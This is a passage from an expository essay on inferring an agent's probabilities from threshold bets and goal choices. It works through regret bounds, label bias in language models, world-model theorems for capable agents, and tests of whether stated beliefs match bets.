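2δ + 1/(4K²).

As with even-odds bets, the assumption is about the agent's performance measured against p, not what the agent wants. Unlike the theorem on even-odds bets, this theorem doesn't require some share of the bets to be clear. A mistake at a threshold close to p barely lowers the agent's performance, but it also moves the average by at most 1/K.

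### Why low regret makes the average accurate

Take a single event. At threshold λ_k the ticket wins with probability p and the lottery with probability λ_k, so the agent gives up a chance of winning equal to

ρ_k = (1 − q_k)(p − λ_k) if λ_k is at most p,

ρ_k = q_k(λ_k − p) if λ_k is above p.

Multiplied out, both lines contain q_kλ_k − q_kp, and the first also contains p − λ_k. The average of ρ_k over all thresholds is therefore

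ρ = A − p·p̂ + B,

where A is the sum of p − λ_k over the thresholds up to p, divided by K, and B is the sum of q_kλ_k over all thresholds, divided by K.

A doesn't depend on the agent. Let J be the number of thresholds up to p. These thresholds add up to J²/(2K), so

A = Jp/K − J²/(2K²) = p²/2 − (p − J/K)²/2.

J/K is p rounded to the nearest multiple of 1/K, so the two differ by at most 1/(2K), and A is at least p²/2 − 1/(8K²).

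B depends on which thresholds the agent takes the ticket at. Among policies with the same average p̂, B is smallest for the one that takes the ticket only at the lowest thresholds. If this policy takes the ticket at exactly the first L thresholds, then p̂ = L/K and B = L²/(2K²) = p̂²/2. If p̂ falls between two multiples of 1/K, the minimum is slightly higher than p̂²/2. So B is always at least p̂²/2.

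Putting these together gives

ρ ≥ p²/2 − p·p̂ + p̂²/2 − 1/(8K²) = (p̂ − p)²/2 − 1/(8K²).

Normalised regret is ρ_k divided by the best achievable chance of winning. That chance is at most 1, so normalised regret is at least ρ_k, and its average over the K thresholds for this event, δ, is at least ρ. Rearranging gives (p̂ − p)² ≤ 2δ + 1/(4K²). Averaging both sides over many events gives the theorem.

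With many thresholds, the term 1/(8K²) vanishes, leaving (p̂ − p)²/2. This is the loss from a false report under the quadratic score with one random threshold, (b − r)²/2, with p̂ in place of the report r and p in place of the belief b, although here the agent reports nothing. An agent that reports r commits to switching once, at r, while a policy can switch back and forth or toss coins. For a given average, doing so can only add to the regret, so the theorem gives an inequality instead of the scoring rule's equation.

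### Ten bets on the bag

Suppose an agent facing the bag picks the worse option with probability 0.1 at every threshold. It takes the ticket with probability 0.9 at the seven thresholds below 0.7 and with probability 0.1 at the three above, so p̂ = (6.3 + 0.3)/10 = 0.66. Its normalised regret is 0.1 × (0.7 − λ)/0.7 at each threshold below 0.7 and 0.1 × (λ − 0.7)/λ at each one above. The regrets sum to 0.350 below 0.7 and 0.051 above, so the average over the ten bets is 0.040. The theorem then limits the mean squared error to 0.083 and the root-mean-square error to 0.29, while the actual error is 0.04.

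An error rate of 0.1 is realistic for some language models. In *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.5 the probability and asked it to choose the action with the lower expected cost. Without reasoning, the model chose that action in 87% to 90% of cases. With medium reasoning effort, it did so reliably.

The table compares five agents, all with p = 0.7 and K = 10.

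| Agent | p̂ | Average normalised regret | Largest error the theorem allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.70 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Tosses a coin at 0.65 and 0.75, otherwise perfect | 0.70 | 0.007 | 0.13 |
| Wrong with probability 0.1 at every threshold | 0.66 | 0.040 | 0.29 |
| Takes the ticket up to 0.85, and with probability 0.6 at 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.040 | 0.29 |
| Tosses a coin at every threshold | 0.50 | 0.200 | 0.63 |

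The bound is loose for the third agent because most of its regret has little effect on the average. Before normalising, the agent gives up 0.029 of its chance of winning per bet, and the shift in the average accounts for only 0.04²/2 = 0.0008 of that. Choosing a 5% lottery over the ticket reduces its chance of winning much more than choosing a 65% lottery does, but moves p̂ no further. Mistakes at thresholds below 0.7 also lower the average while those above 0.7 raise it, so they partly cancel.

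The fourth agent has the same regret as the third, but its mistakes all lie just above p and point the same way, so it is off by 0.26. That is the largest error possible with that regret on this bag. An evaluator who knows only the regret can't rule this agent out, so δ alone can't justify a guarantee much better than 0.29.

With K = 1, the only threshold is one half, and p̂ is the probability that the agent takes the ticket there. The theorem then allows an error of 0.5 even with no regret. A perfect agent with p just above one half has p̂ = 1, so the error is close to 0.5. The observer again learns only which side of one half p is on. Ten thresholds are enough to tell 0.51 from 0.99, even for the ball sealed in its box, because a perfect agent takes the ticket at five of them when p is 0.51 and at all ten when p is 0.99.

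### How many thresholds and how many offers

More thresholds reduce the rounding error but do nothing about the agent's mistakes. The table gives the guaranteed root-mean-square error.

| K | δ = 0 | δ = 0.001 | δ = 0.01 | δ = 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| 5 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.29 |
| 50 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.28 |

At a regret of 0.01, going from ten thresholds to fifty lowers the guaranteed maximum error only from 0.15 to 0.14. To guarantee an error of at most 0.1 with ten thresholds, the evaluator needs a regret below 0.004. Healy and Kagel could use 100 thresholds because people named only their switching point, but an observer who records every choice has to make every offer separately.

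The theorem treats each q_k as known, but an observer usually has to estimate it from a limited number of offers. With n independent offers at a threshold, the standard error of the estimated q_k is √(q_k(1 − q_k)/n). For q_k = 0.9 and n = 20 this is 0.067. The errors at different thresholds partly cancel in the average, so the standard error of p̂ is at most 1/(2√(nK)), or 0.035 for 20 offers at each of ten thresholds. For the agent that errs a tenth of the time it is 0.021. Sampling errors are independent of the agent's own mistakes, so the limit on the mean squared error becomes

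2δ + 1/(4K²) + 1/(4nK).

The last term depends only on the total number of offers. An observer with 200 offers who only needs p̂ should therefore make one offer at each of 200 thresholds, which adds no sampling error and almost removes the rounding error. Repeated offers at one threshold help show whether the agent randomises there, but an agent that chooses the ticket in all 20 offers may still be randomising. With q_k = 0.86, it would do this about one time in twenty.

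Sometimes the observer can avoid sampling. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) calculates the choice probabilities of open models from the scores they give to each possible next token. For closed models, it uses repeated choices, or the probabilities of the first token if the provider reveals them. All these models answered with a single token, without reasoning first. If a model reasons before it answers, its choice depends on the reasoning it happens to write, so the observer has to sample whole responses.

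Those samples also need to be independent. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, had models write several passages of reasoning about the same case and then sampled several stated probabilities after each. About half the variation in the stated probabilities came from differences between the passages. If choices vary in the same way, 20 choices, five after each of four passages, carry about as much information as seven independent ones. It is better to have the model reason afresh for every offer.

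### Keep the bets apart

The observer also has to decide how to present the thresholds. Brown and Healy (2018), in *Separated decisions*, found that paying for one randomly chosen row distorted people's choices when they saw all the rows together in one list. The distortion disappeared when the rows appeared in random order on separate screens, but more people switched back and forth between the options.

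An observer can't find a single switching point if the agent switches back and forth. Sun and colleagues asked language models for decisions at nine thresholds and inferred a belief only if the model switched exactly once. Averaging the decisions doesn't require this exclusion. An agent that takes the ticket at 0.75 but not at 0.65 gets the same p̂ as one that does the opposite, and the regret in the theorem already includes the inconsistency. So there is little reason to show the bets in one list, which may encourage an agent to give answers that merely look consistent.

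For a language model, the equivalent of a separate screen is a fresh context with no earlier answers in it. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, asked for every decision in this way. Their prompts never mentioned a threshold or a lottery. They stated the cost of acting when the event does not happen, c₁, and the cost of failing to act when it does, c₂. In one example, unnecessary academic support for a student costs 100, and failing to support a student who then drops out costs 1,000. Acting lowers the expected cost by

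p·c₂ − (1 − p)·c₁ = (c₁ + c₂)(p − λ), where λ = c₁/(c₁ + c₂).

This is a threshold bet at λ = 0.091 with a stake of 1,100. Costs are often more natural than lotteries, but the observer has to check whether the stakes differ between thresholds. Yamin and colleagues used five pairs of costs with totals ranging from 2 to 12, so a mistake at one threshold can cost six times as much as an equally large one at another. Scaling each pair to the same total removes the difference. Their thresholds, at about 0.09, 0.17, 0.5, 0.83 and 0.91, are also too unevenly spaced for a simple average, and a perfect agent makes the same five choices at a probability of 0.6 as at 0.8. This didn't matter in their study, which tested whether decisions followed from stated beliefs and didn't try to recover probabilities.

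### A lean towards one option

Suppose the event ticket is always option A and the lottery always option B. One time in five, the agent picks A without considering the bet, and otherwise it chooses the better option. With p = 0.7, it takes the ticket every time at the seven lower thresholds and one time in five at the three upper ones, so p̂ = (7 + 0.6)/10 = 0.76. Its average normalised regret is only 0.010, so its performance looks fine even though the estimate is 0.06 too high.

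The observer then swaps the labels so that the lottery is option A. The agent now takes the ticket with probability 0.8 at the lower thresholds and never at the upper ones, and p̂ falls to 0.56. The contents of the bag haven't changed, so the difference of 0.20, which equals the lean, must come from the labels. With 20 offers at each threshold in both arrangements, the standard error of the difference is about 0.03, so the observer is very unlikely to miss a lean of this size.

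Averaging the two estimates gives 0.66, which is still too low. Averaged over the two arrangements, the agent takes the ticket with probability 0.9 at thresholds below 0.7 and 0.1 at thresholds above it, exactly like the agent that errs a tenth of the time. Swapping has therefore replaced the bias towards A with a bias towards one half. The observer can remove this bias too by dividing the lower estimate by one minus the lean, which gives 0.56/0.8 = 0.70.

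The correction assumes that the lean towards A is equally strong at every threshold. If an agent favours A only when the two options are nearly equal in value, the correction goes too far. Choices at extreme thresholds help distinguish these two cases. If p = 0.7 and the ticket is option A, an agent with a constant lean takes the ticket over a 95% lottery one time in five, while an agent that uses the label only to break near-ties almost never takes it.

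Models can be biased toward a label, such as the letter A, or a position, such as first in the list. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, describes a dispute over which bias is stronger and cites a finding that 43 models were biased toward "A" even when the order of the options was random. Presenting two options in both orders doubles the number of queries. Varying labels and positions independently requires four versions of each bet.

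Position bias is smaller in larger models. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, moved the correct answer among the four positions of multiple-choice questions. In one prompt format, the accuracy of the small model Qwen3-1.7B fell by 56.9 percentage points when the correct answer moved from A to B. For GPT-5.2, the gap between the best and worst positions averaged 4.4 points over four formats, and a DeepSeek model that reasoned at length showed almost no gap. But those questions have clearly right answers, while the ticket and the lottery are almost equally good near an agent's switching point, so a slight preference for one position may decide more of the choices there.

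Swapping labels doesn't reveal a lean towards or away from the event ticket itself, because that lean is the same under either label. Smolin and Wilder found that weaker models often needed a higher degree of belief before acting if the prompt described the action as placing a bet, though the effect was largely absent in the strongest models. The observer can check for such a lean by running the procedure again with tickets on blue, since the estimates for red and blue should add up to 1. An agent that takes the event ticket without thinking one time in five gives 0.76 for red and 0.44 for blue. These add up to 1.20, and the excess of 0.20 is again the lean.

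### Average the choices or fit a curve

Psychologists have long faced the same problem in perception experiments, where the chance of a certain response changes gradually with the strength of a signal. One of their methods is averaging, which they call *Spearman–Kärber*. *Evidence against independence of peripheral latencies and central threshold in temporal-order perception* uses a version of it because it assumes no particular shape for the curve. The researchers had to decide where the curve reaches 0 and 1, and to smooth out values that were out of order. With threshold bets, the task fixes the ends of the curve, because a lottery that never wins can't beat the ticket and one that always wins can't lose to it. Smoothing isn't needed either if the observer made equally many offers at each threshold, since replacing neighbouring out-of-order values with their average, as is usual, then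 leaves p̂ unchanged.

The alternative is to fit a curve and find the threshold at which it crosses one half. Smolin and Wilder use

ln(q/(1 − q)) = α + β·[ln(b/(1 − b)) − ln(λ/(1 − λ))],

where b is the belief they attribute to the model, β is the steepness of the switch and α is a lean towards acting. If α = 0, the curve crosses one half exactly at λ = b.

A fitted curve can do better than the average when an agent switches gradually and its belief is near 0 or 1. With b = 0.9, α = 0 and β = 1, the ten choice probabilities fall from 0.99 at λ = 0.05 to 0.32 at λ = 0.95, and their average is 0.82. The average is too low because the agent can mistakenly refuse the ticket at the nine thresholds below 0.9 but can mistakenly accept it only at the one above. A fitted curve would give 0.9 if it had the right shape, though the theorem does not cover fitted curves.

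Bets on one event can't separate the belief b from the lean α either, because a higher b and a stronger lean shift the curve in the same way. Smolin and Wilder fix the scale by using the model's stated probabilities. An observer who wants an estimate that doesn't depend on any report can instead estimate α by swapping the options or using events with known probabilities.

Some mistakes don't depend on the threshold, like those of the agent that errs a tenth of the time everywhere. Wichmann and Hill (2001) call these mistakes lapses and fit the curve in a way that keeps them from biasing it. That agent's lapse rate is visible at the ends of the curve, where q is 0.9 and 0.1 instead of 1 and 0. Correcting the average for lapses gives (0.66 − 0.1)/0.8 = 0.70. Wichmann and Hill also recommend using the bootstrap, which simulates many repetitions of the experiment, to estimate the uncertainty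 of a fitted curve.

With a fitted curve, the observer can use earlier answers to choose each new threshold, concentrating the offers near the switching point. The simple average is then no longer valid, because it would give too much weight to the crowded part of the scale. Chopin, Szinte and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison of methods for quick estimation of psychometric thresholds*, compared methods that adapt to earlier answers in simulated experiments of 60 to 120 trials. One criterion was how often a method fails to detect that a participant is answering at random. This matters for threshold bets too, because an agent that tosses a coin every time has p̂ = 0.5, the same as an agent that thinks the event is as likely as not.

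So the observer should look at all the q_k before averaging them. If an agent takes the ticket eight times in ten at every threshold, p̂ is 0.8 whatever the bag contains. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026), open language models decided whether to answer when the prompt stated both the probability that their answer was correct and the probability required. When the required probability rose by 0.40, the point at which two of the model families switched from abstaining to answering rose by only 0.07 to 0.31, and their response to the stated probability was far from a step function.

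If a model switches sharply from betting to declining but does so at the wrong threshold, the error is harder to notice. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that when GPT-4o's confidence in an answer was 80%, it declined to answer half the time at a required confidence of only about 46%. An observer who saw only the choices would put the model's confidence at 46%, and checking the steepness of the curve or swapping the labels might not reveal the error. Bets on draws from a bag with known contents would reveal it.

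## Recover transition probabilities from goals in an environment

A threshold bet requires a lottery with a known chance of winning, and most environments don't contain one. If the agent can repeat an action, the observer can instead use the number of successes in several tries as a scale.

Suppose the agent is in a building where one room contains the bag. Drawing a red ball takes the agent to the red room, and drawing a blue one takes it to the blue room. The ball goes back into the bag, and the agent can walk back and draw again. In reinforcement learning, each room is a *state*, and the chance that an action in one state leads to another is a *transition probability*. The observer wants to learn the probability that drawing a ball takes the agent from the room with the bag to the red room, which is p = 0.7.

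The observer sets a goal with n draws and a cut-off k. The agent must first choose L or R, then make all n draws. It succeeds with L if at most k draws are red, and with R if more than k are red. Let F(k) be the probability that at most k draws are red, which follows from the binomial distribution. L succeeds with probability F(k) and R with probability 1 − F(k), so each goal is an even-odds bet. The table shows some of these bets for n = 10.

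| k | F(k) | Better first action | Regret of the other action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.047 | R | 0.95 |
| 5 | 0.150 | R | 0.82 |
| 6 | 0.350 | R | 0.46 |
| 7 | 0.617 | L | 0.38 |
| 8 | 0.851 | L | 0.82 |
| 9 | 0.972 | L | 0.97 |

A perfect agent takes R at the seven cut-offs from 0 to 6 and L at the four from 7 to 10. It would make the same choices for any p between about 0.645 and 0.74, so each cut-off works like the threshold λ of a threshold bet. The observer counts the choices of R, subtracts one half and divides by n, which gives 6.5/10 = 0.65. If the agent chooses wrongly only at k = 7, the estimate rises to 0.75. The regret at that cut-off is 0.38, but the average regret over all eleven is about 0.035.

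The observer needs only the agent's first action for each goal and never has to watch a draw. But the draws must be independent, so the method does not work for the ball sealed in its box.

### A theorem about capable agents

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that this method works for every transition in an environment if the agent is capable enough. The paper calls an approximation of all the transition probabilities a *world model*. The proof assumes that the environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, that its transition probabilities never change, and that the agent can get from any state to any other. It also assumes that the agent always sees which state it is in and never randomises.

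They also assume that the agent's normalised regret is at most δ on every goal up to a certain *depth*, the number of successive steps the goal prescribes. A goal with n tries has depth 2n + 1, because the first action is one step and each try adds two, drawing from the bag and then arriving in the right room.

The goals have no time limit, so an agent that keeps trying will get back to the bag with probability 1. The best probability of success is therefore F(k) after L and 1 − F(k) after R, however the other rooms are connected.

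Let k\* be the first cut-off at which the agent takes L. Since its regret there is at most δ, F(k\*) must be at least (1 − δ)(1 − F(k\*)). Its choice of R at the previous cut-off gives a similar condition from the other side. Rearranging the two conditions gives

P(X ≤ k\*) ≥ (1 − δ)/(2 − δ) and P(X ≥ k\*) ≥ (1 − δ)/(2 − δ).

With no regret, both fractions are one half, so k\* is a median of X. With some regret, k\* can move away from the median, but not into the far tails of the distribution. By a one-sided version of Chebyshev's inequality, X is t or more standard deviations above its mean with probability at most 1/(1 + t²), and the same holds below the mean. For k\* to satisfy both conditions, t² can be at most 1/(1 − δ). The mean of X is np and its standard deviation is √(np(1 − p)), so

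|k\*/n − p| ≤ √(p(1 − p)/(n(1 − δ))).

With p = 0.7 and δ = 0.1, the largest possible error is 0.15 for goals with ten tries and 0.05 for goals with a hundred. Even an agent with only a tenth of the best possible success rate (δ = 0.9) reveals p to within 0.015 if the goals have 10,000 tries.

But a fixed δ becomes harder to achieve as n grows, because the agent needs a more accurate belief to do well at every cut-off. Suppose the agent believes that red has probability 0.71. With 100 tries, it chooses wrongly only at k = 70, where its regret is 0.14. With 10,000 tries, it chooses wrongly at a hundred cut-offs, and its regret at the worst of them is 0.98.

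The published algorithm tries each k in turn until the agent takes L, and returns (k\* − ½)/n. The ½ comes from approximating the binomial distribution with a normal curve without correcting for X being a whole number. Subtracting it makes the estimate worse in the example, where 7/10 is exactly right, but the effect vanishes as n grows. Richens and colleagues note that a binary search would be much faster. The proof needs only two neighbouring cut-offs where the agent switches from R to L, and seven questions are enough to find such a pair among 101 cut-offs.

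### What the experiments recovered

Richens and colleagues tested a simpler version of the algorithm in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action had at most five possible results. Their agents learned a model of the environment from 500 to 10,000 steps of random movement and used it to plan. The algorithm had access only to the agents' choices. The table gives the average error of the recovered probabilities, over ten agents for each amount of training.

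| Largest goal depth | 500 steps | 2,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.077 | 0.034 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.031 |

Increasing the depth beyond 50 hardly reduced the error. The remaining error presumably came from the agents' own models, because precise questions recover an agent's model accurately even when that model is poor. At every amount of training, the agents failed completely on some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. Their average error still fell with depth at about the rate the theorem predicts.

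These agents had explicit models, so the experiment shows that an observer can infer a model from an agent's choices, but not that agents built without a model acquire one. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (2026) addresses that question more directly by studying agents that learn only *Q-values*, which are estimates of how well each action will serve a goal. It recovers the transition probabilities from these values. The method remained accurate in experiments with sets of goals that fell well short of its theoretical requirements, but the observer needs access to the Q-values, not just the choices.

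### Randomising agents and average regret

Nayebi lets the agent randomise and limits its regret only on average. If q_k is the probability that the agent takes L at cut-off k, the estimate is

p̂ = [(1 − q₀) + (1 − q₁) + … + (1 − q_n) − ½]/n,

replaced by 0 or 1 if it falls outside that range. For an agent that never randomises, the sum is the number of times it takes R. An agent that picks the wrong side with probability 0.1 at each of the eleven cut-offs has an expected count of 6.7, which gives an estimate of 0.62.

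For Theorem 1, the evaluator draws a transition and a cut-off at random, with every combination equally likely. If the average normalised regret is at most δ̄, then for any γ between 0 and ½ the average error of p̂ is at most

2t · (average of √(p(1 − p)/n)) + δ̄/c(γ) + a term of order 1/n,

where t = √((1 + 2γ)/(1 − 2γ)) and c(γ) = 4γ/(1 + 2γ), as for a single even-odds bet.

The proof considers one transition at a time. A cut-off k is clear if its margin, |F(k) − ½|, is at least γ. At every clear cut-off, the bound for a single even-odds bet applies, so the wrong-bet probability w_k is at most the regret divided by c(γ). Failing to complete the draws only adds to the regret, so the bound still holds.

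A perfect agent takes R at exactly M cut-offs, where M is the smallest k for which F(k) is at least one half. A wrong-bet probability of w_k changes the expected count by at most w_k. At the close cut-offs, where the margin is below γ, regret doesn't limit w_k, so it could be as high as 1. The expected count therefore differs from M by at most the number of close cut-offs plus the total regret divided by c(γ).

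Nayebi uses the one-sided Chebyshev inequality again to bound the number of close cut-offs. If k is at least t standard deviations above the mean, with t at least 1, then F(k) is at least t²/(1 + t²), and the margin is at least (t² − 1)/(2(1 + t²)). Setting this last bound equal to γ gives the t in the theorem. The same argument works below the mean, so the close cut-offs all lie within t standard deviations of the mean, and there are at most 2t√(np(1 − p)) + 2 of them.

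Finally, M is within 1 of np. Dividing the errors by n and averaging over the transitions gives the theorem.

With n = 100, γ = 0.25, p = 0.7 and an average regret of 0.02, the first term is 0.159 and the second is 0.030, so the limit is about 0.19 plus the term of order 1/n. The constants in the proof make that last term about 3.5/n, or 0.035. With ten tries it would be 0.35, and the theorem would put almost no constraint on the error.

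The bound is very loose. By direct calculation, when p = 0.7 and n = 100, an agent with an average regret of 0.02 over the cut-offs can't move the estimate more than about 0.05 away from p. The proof allows for almost 18 close cut-offs, but there are only six, from 67 to 72. Nayebi acknowledges that the Chebyshev step can be loose for small n and that a sharper inequality would improve the constants.

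The term δ̄/c(γ) does not shrink as n grows, unlike the error in the earlier theorem. An average regret of 0.02 is compatible with complete failure on one transition in fifty, and using longer goals does not rule this out.

Averaging over every transition also makes low regret easy to achieve in a large environment. Suppose there are 1,000 states and each action has one certain result. For any state and action, 999 of the 1,000 possible transitions have probability 0. An agent that always takes L, whatever the goal, is wrong only about the remaining one, so its average regret is just under 0.001. The theorem holds, but the estimated probability is 0 for every transition, including the certain ones, with an average error of 0.001. An evaluator should therefore check the important transitions separately. The proof permits this because it bounds each transition's error by that transition's own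 regret.

### Runs of successes and hidden states

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, by Santiago Cifuentes, also allows randomising agents but still limits regret on every goal. The limit must be below one half, because an agent can keep its regret at or below one half by tossing a coin for its first action and then completing its draws. With n = 100, p = 0.7 and δ = 0.02, the largest possible error is 0.07, compared with 0.046 for an agent that never randomises.

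Cifuentes also simplifies the goals. "More than six reds in ten draws" covers 176 sequences of colours. In the simpler goals, which are like those that Richens and colleagues used in their experiments, the agent chooses between only two sequences, a run of reds and a run of blues. With p = 0.7, ten reds in a row have probability 0.028, two blues 0.090 and three blues 0.027. A perfect agent therefore prefers two blues to ten reds, and ten reds to three blues. Solving p¹⁰ = (1 − p)^2.5, where 2.5 is halfway between the two blue run lengths, gives an estimate of 0.72 for p.

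For agents that don't randomise, the error with these goals shrinks roughly in proportion to (log n)/n, faster than the 1/√n in the general bound of Richens and colleagues. Each extra blue ball multiplies the probability of the run by 0.3, so an agent whose regret is always below 0.4 can choose wrongly for at most one run length. With the original goals, the number of cut-offs at which such an agent could choose wrongly grows with √n.

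The drawback is that both runs soon become extremely unlikely. A run of 100 reds has a probability of about 3 in 10^16, so an evaluator could not measure regret on such a goal by counting successes and would have to calculate it from a known value of p.

A further theorem extends the result to agents that can't see which state they are in. An agent that moves at random will eventually make all its draws, with probability 1, so it only has to get the first decision right. Cifuentes calls this theorem counterintuitive, since an agent can achieve such a goal without ever knowing it. The theorem depends on the goals referring to the real states instead of the agent's observations, and on slowness not being penalized.

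### Certify one transition at a time

In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) object to assuming that an agent is good at everything. They prove that if an agent is not optimal, never randomises and chooses actions based only on its current state, then for any δ below 1, its regret exceeds δ on some sufficiently deep goal. They therefore examine transitions individually.

Their goals offer a choice between exactly r successes and exactly r + 1 successes in n tries. The second is more likely when p is above (r + 1)/(n + 1), so the thresholds are evenly spaced. With n = 10 and p = 0.7, a perfect agent first prefers the smaller number at r = 7, and the estimate is 7.5/11 = 0.68. If the agent's regret on these goals is at most δ, with δ below one half, the error is at most

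[1/(2(n + 1)) + δp(1 − p)]/(1 − 2δ).

For n = 100, p = 0.7 and δ = 0.02, this is about 0.01.

In experiments with 20 states and n = 100, Lu and colleagues report an average error bound of 0.67 percentage points under their theorem and 5.31 under that of Richens and colleagues. The comparison appears to use 100 tries for the new theorem but a depth of 100, or about 50 tries, for the old one. With 100 tries for both, the old bound would be about 3.7 points, still far above 0.67. In the earlier paper's approximation for small δ, the part of the error due to regret shrinks as 1/√n. That part doesn't shrink with n in the new bound, so the older goals may be better when n is very large.

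The procedure certifies a transition only if the true p is compatible with all the agent's choices, so the evaluator must know p or have a good estimate of it. This makes the procedure useful for finding where an agent is reliable, but not for discovering an unknown probability. In a maze with 625 states, the researchers put a key and a door at certified transitions, and the agent regularly fetched the key and opened the door. When they put a pen and paper at transitions that failed certification, the agent often got stuck in loops. The procedure checks only first actions, so an agent that commits to the right side and then never completes its draws would also pass.

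Lu and colleagues also show why the evaluator needs some outside knowledge of p. An agent that performs badly in the real environment may look competent in an imaginary one. If the agent believes that red has probability 0.4, it makes the same choices as a perfect agent would if 40% of the balls were red, so the evaluator can't detect the mistake from those choices alone.

### Limits of the method

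Few agents have reason to practise drawing at most six red balls in ten, and an agent that is good at ordinary tasks may respond to such a goal almost at random. Richens and colleagues note that their proof requires competence at only a small set of simple goals. They expect other sets of tasks to work too, but leave finding them to future work. Until someone finds a set made up of ordinary tasks, we can't learn much from the theorem about an agent that is good only at ordinary tasks.

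The assumption that the agent can reach every state from every other is also restrictive, because it excludes irreversible actions. For example, a company can drill a particular oil well only once, so it can use a threshold bet, which needs only one drilling, but it can't ask its geologist's agent to aim for at most six successes in ten drillings of that well.

A goal with a single try is an even-odds bet on p, so the agent's choice reveals only whether p is above or below one half. Richens and colleagues prove the stronger result that when an agent's goals concern only the state immediately after its first action, even perfect choices place no limit on any transition probability. This is because if every action had the same effects, all choices would be equally good, whatever those effects were.

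Even complete knowledge of the transition probabilities wouldn't answer some questions about cause and effect. Suppose a machine tosses a hidden fair coin and has two levers. In one version, both levers show the result of the toss, and in another the right-hand lever reverses it. Each lever shows heads half the time in both versions, so the transition probabilities are the same. But if someone pulls the left-hand lever and sees heads, the right-hand one would have shown heads in the first version and tails in the second. Nayebi uses an example of this kind to prove that even a perfect agent's choices don't generally determine what would have happened after a different action.

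An observer may also recover a probability that the agent doesn't represent anywhere. An agent could store a list of first actions, R up to k = 6 and L from k = 7, and then act at random until it has made its ten draws. The observer would still get 0.65 from the list. Richens and colleagues claim only that the policy contains the information, not that the agent uses it to plan or knows anything about its environment. Still, with correct lists for every transition and for large n, an observer could simulate the whole environment.

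Like the theorems on single bets, these results recover p, not b. Richens and colleagues note that if an observer instead assumes the agent's choices are nearly the best according to its own model, the same algorithm recovers the probabilities in that model, with the same error bound. As with a single bet, the observer must then assume that the agent acts on its beliefs.

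## Test whether reports and bets agree

If an agent can both answer questions and place bets, the observer can estimate the same belief in two ways. Suppose the agent says that red has a probability of 0.6. The observer can then offer threshold bets on both sides of that number, such as 0.5 and 0.7. An agent that believes what it said and wants to win takes the ticket on red at 0.5 and the lottery at 0.7.

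The observer needs both bets because an agent that always takes the ticket passes the 0.5 bet whatever it believes, and one that always takes the lottery passes the 0.7 bet. The observer should also repeat the bets, because an agent that reports honestly but picks the worse option 10% of the time will contradict its report on at least one of the two bets 19% of the time. Passing both shows only that the agent's belief probably lies between 0.5 and 0.7. Thresholds closer to 0.6 would narrow this range but make mistaken choices more likely.

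### What a disagreement can mean

Suppose an agent has had only a glimpse into the bag. It reports a probability of 0.6 but chooses a lottery with a 0.5 chance of winning over the ticket, even though its report implies that the ticket is more likely to win. The report may be wrong, or the agent may have misunderstood the bet. The agent may also care about something besides winning, such as avoiding bets with unknown odds, or it may have no stable belief.

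| Explanation | Ticket on blue, or a 50% lottery? | Ticket on red from a bag known to be 60% red, or a 50% lottery? | Same questions again, from a fresh start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong report (really believes 0.4) | Ticket | Ticket | Same answers |
| Takes the lottery because it misunderstands the bet | Lottery | Lottery | Same answers |
| Dislikes unknown odds | Lottery | Ticket | Same answers |
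| No stable belief | Varies | Ticket | Answers vary |

No belief about the colours can explain a strict preference for the 50% lottery over both the red ticket and the blue ticket. The probabilities of red and blue add up to 1, so at least one colour has a probability of 50% or more, and its ticket is at least as good as the lottery. Economists call a dislike of unknown odds *ambiguity aversion*.

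These questions don't reveal whether an agent has a private stake in the draw. An agent that reported red as more likely may still take the ticket on blue because it needs the reward more if the ball is blue, and an agent whose report was wrong would make the same choice. To distinguish the two, the observer can offer a bet on a second bag with the same contents, whose draw doesn't affect the agent's other affairs. If the agent now bets on red, its stake in the first draw explains why it chose blue.

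### People who state beliefs and then play

Economists have compared reports with choices by asking people to predict an opponent's move and then play against that opponent. A player's stated probabilities determine which move has the highest expected payoff, so each move is a bet, and the game's payoffs set the probability at which a different move becomes best.

Nyarko and Schotter (2002), in *An Experimental Study of Belief Learning Using Elicited Beliefs*, had people play a two-action game 60 times. Before each round, players stated how likely their opponent was to choose each action, and a quadratic scoring rule rewarded accuracy. About three quarters of the players' moves were the best response to the belief they had just stated.

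Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker (2008) found less agreement in *Stated Beliefs and Play in Normal-Form Games*. Their participants played 14 games with three actions each and got no feedback between games. Almost half the time, they failed to choose the best response to their own stated beliefs. Random play would be a best response to the stated belief half the time with two actions and a third of the time with three. On a scale from random play to perfect agreement, participants in the first study were halfway along, and those in this one were only a little more than a quarter of the way.

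Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker suggest that people see a game differently when predicting an opponent's move than when choosing their own. They think about what the opponent stands to gain when predicting, but pay less attention to this when choosing and act more as if the opponent might do anything. If so, players report their beliefs sincerely but act on different ones. The mismatch may also arise because players make mistakes when two actions are nearly equal in value, or because they care about the opponent's payoff as well as their own.

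Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* that studies of this kind usually have to assume what people want, for example that they prefer more money to less. Asking people for a belief can also change what they do next. Researchers avoid this with language models by using a fresh context for each question.

### Models that bet against their own forecasts

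In *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) asked seven language models to bet on questions from the forecasting site Metaculus that had opened after the models' training data ended. They obtained each model's probability both by asking for it and by calculating it from token probabilities. They then showed the model the market's probability and told it to bet up to a fixed amount in line with its beliefs. A model that assigns an event a probability of 0.8 should bet on it if the market's probability is 0.6, and against it if the market's probability is 0.9.

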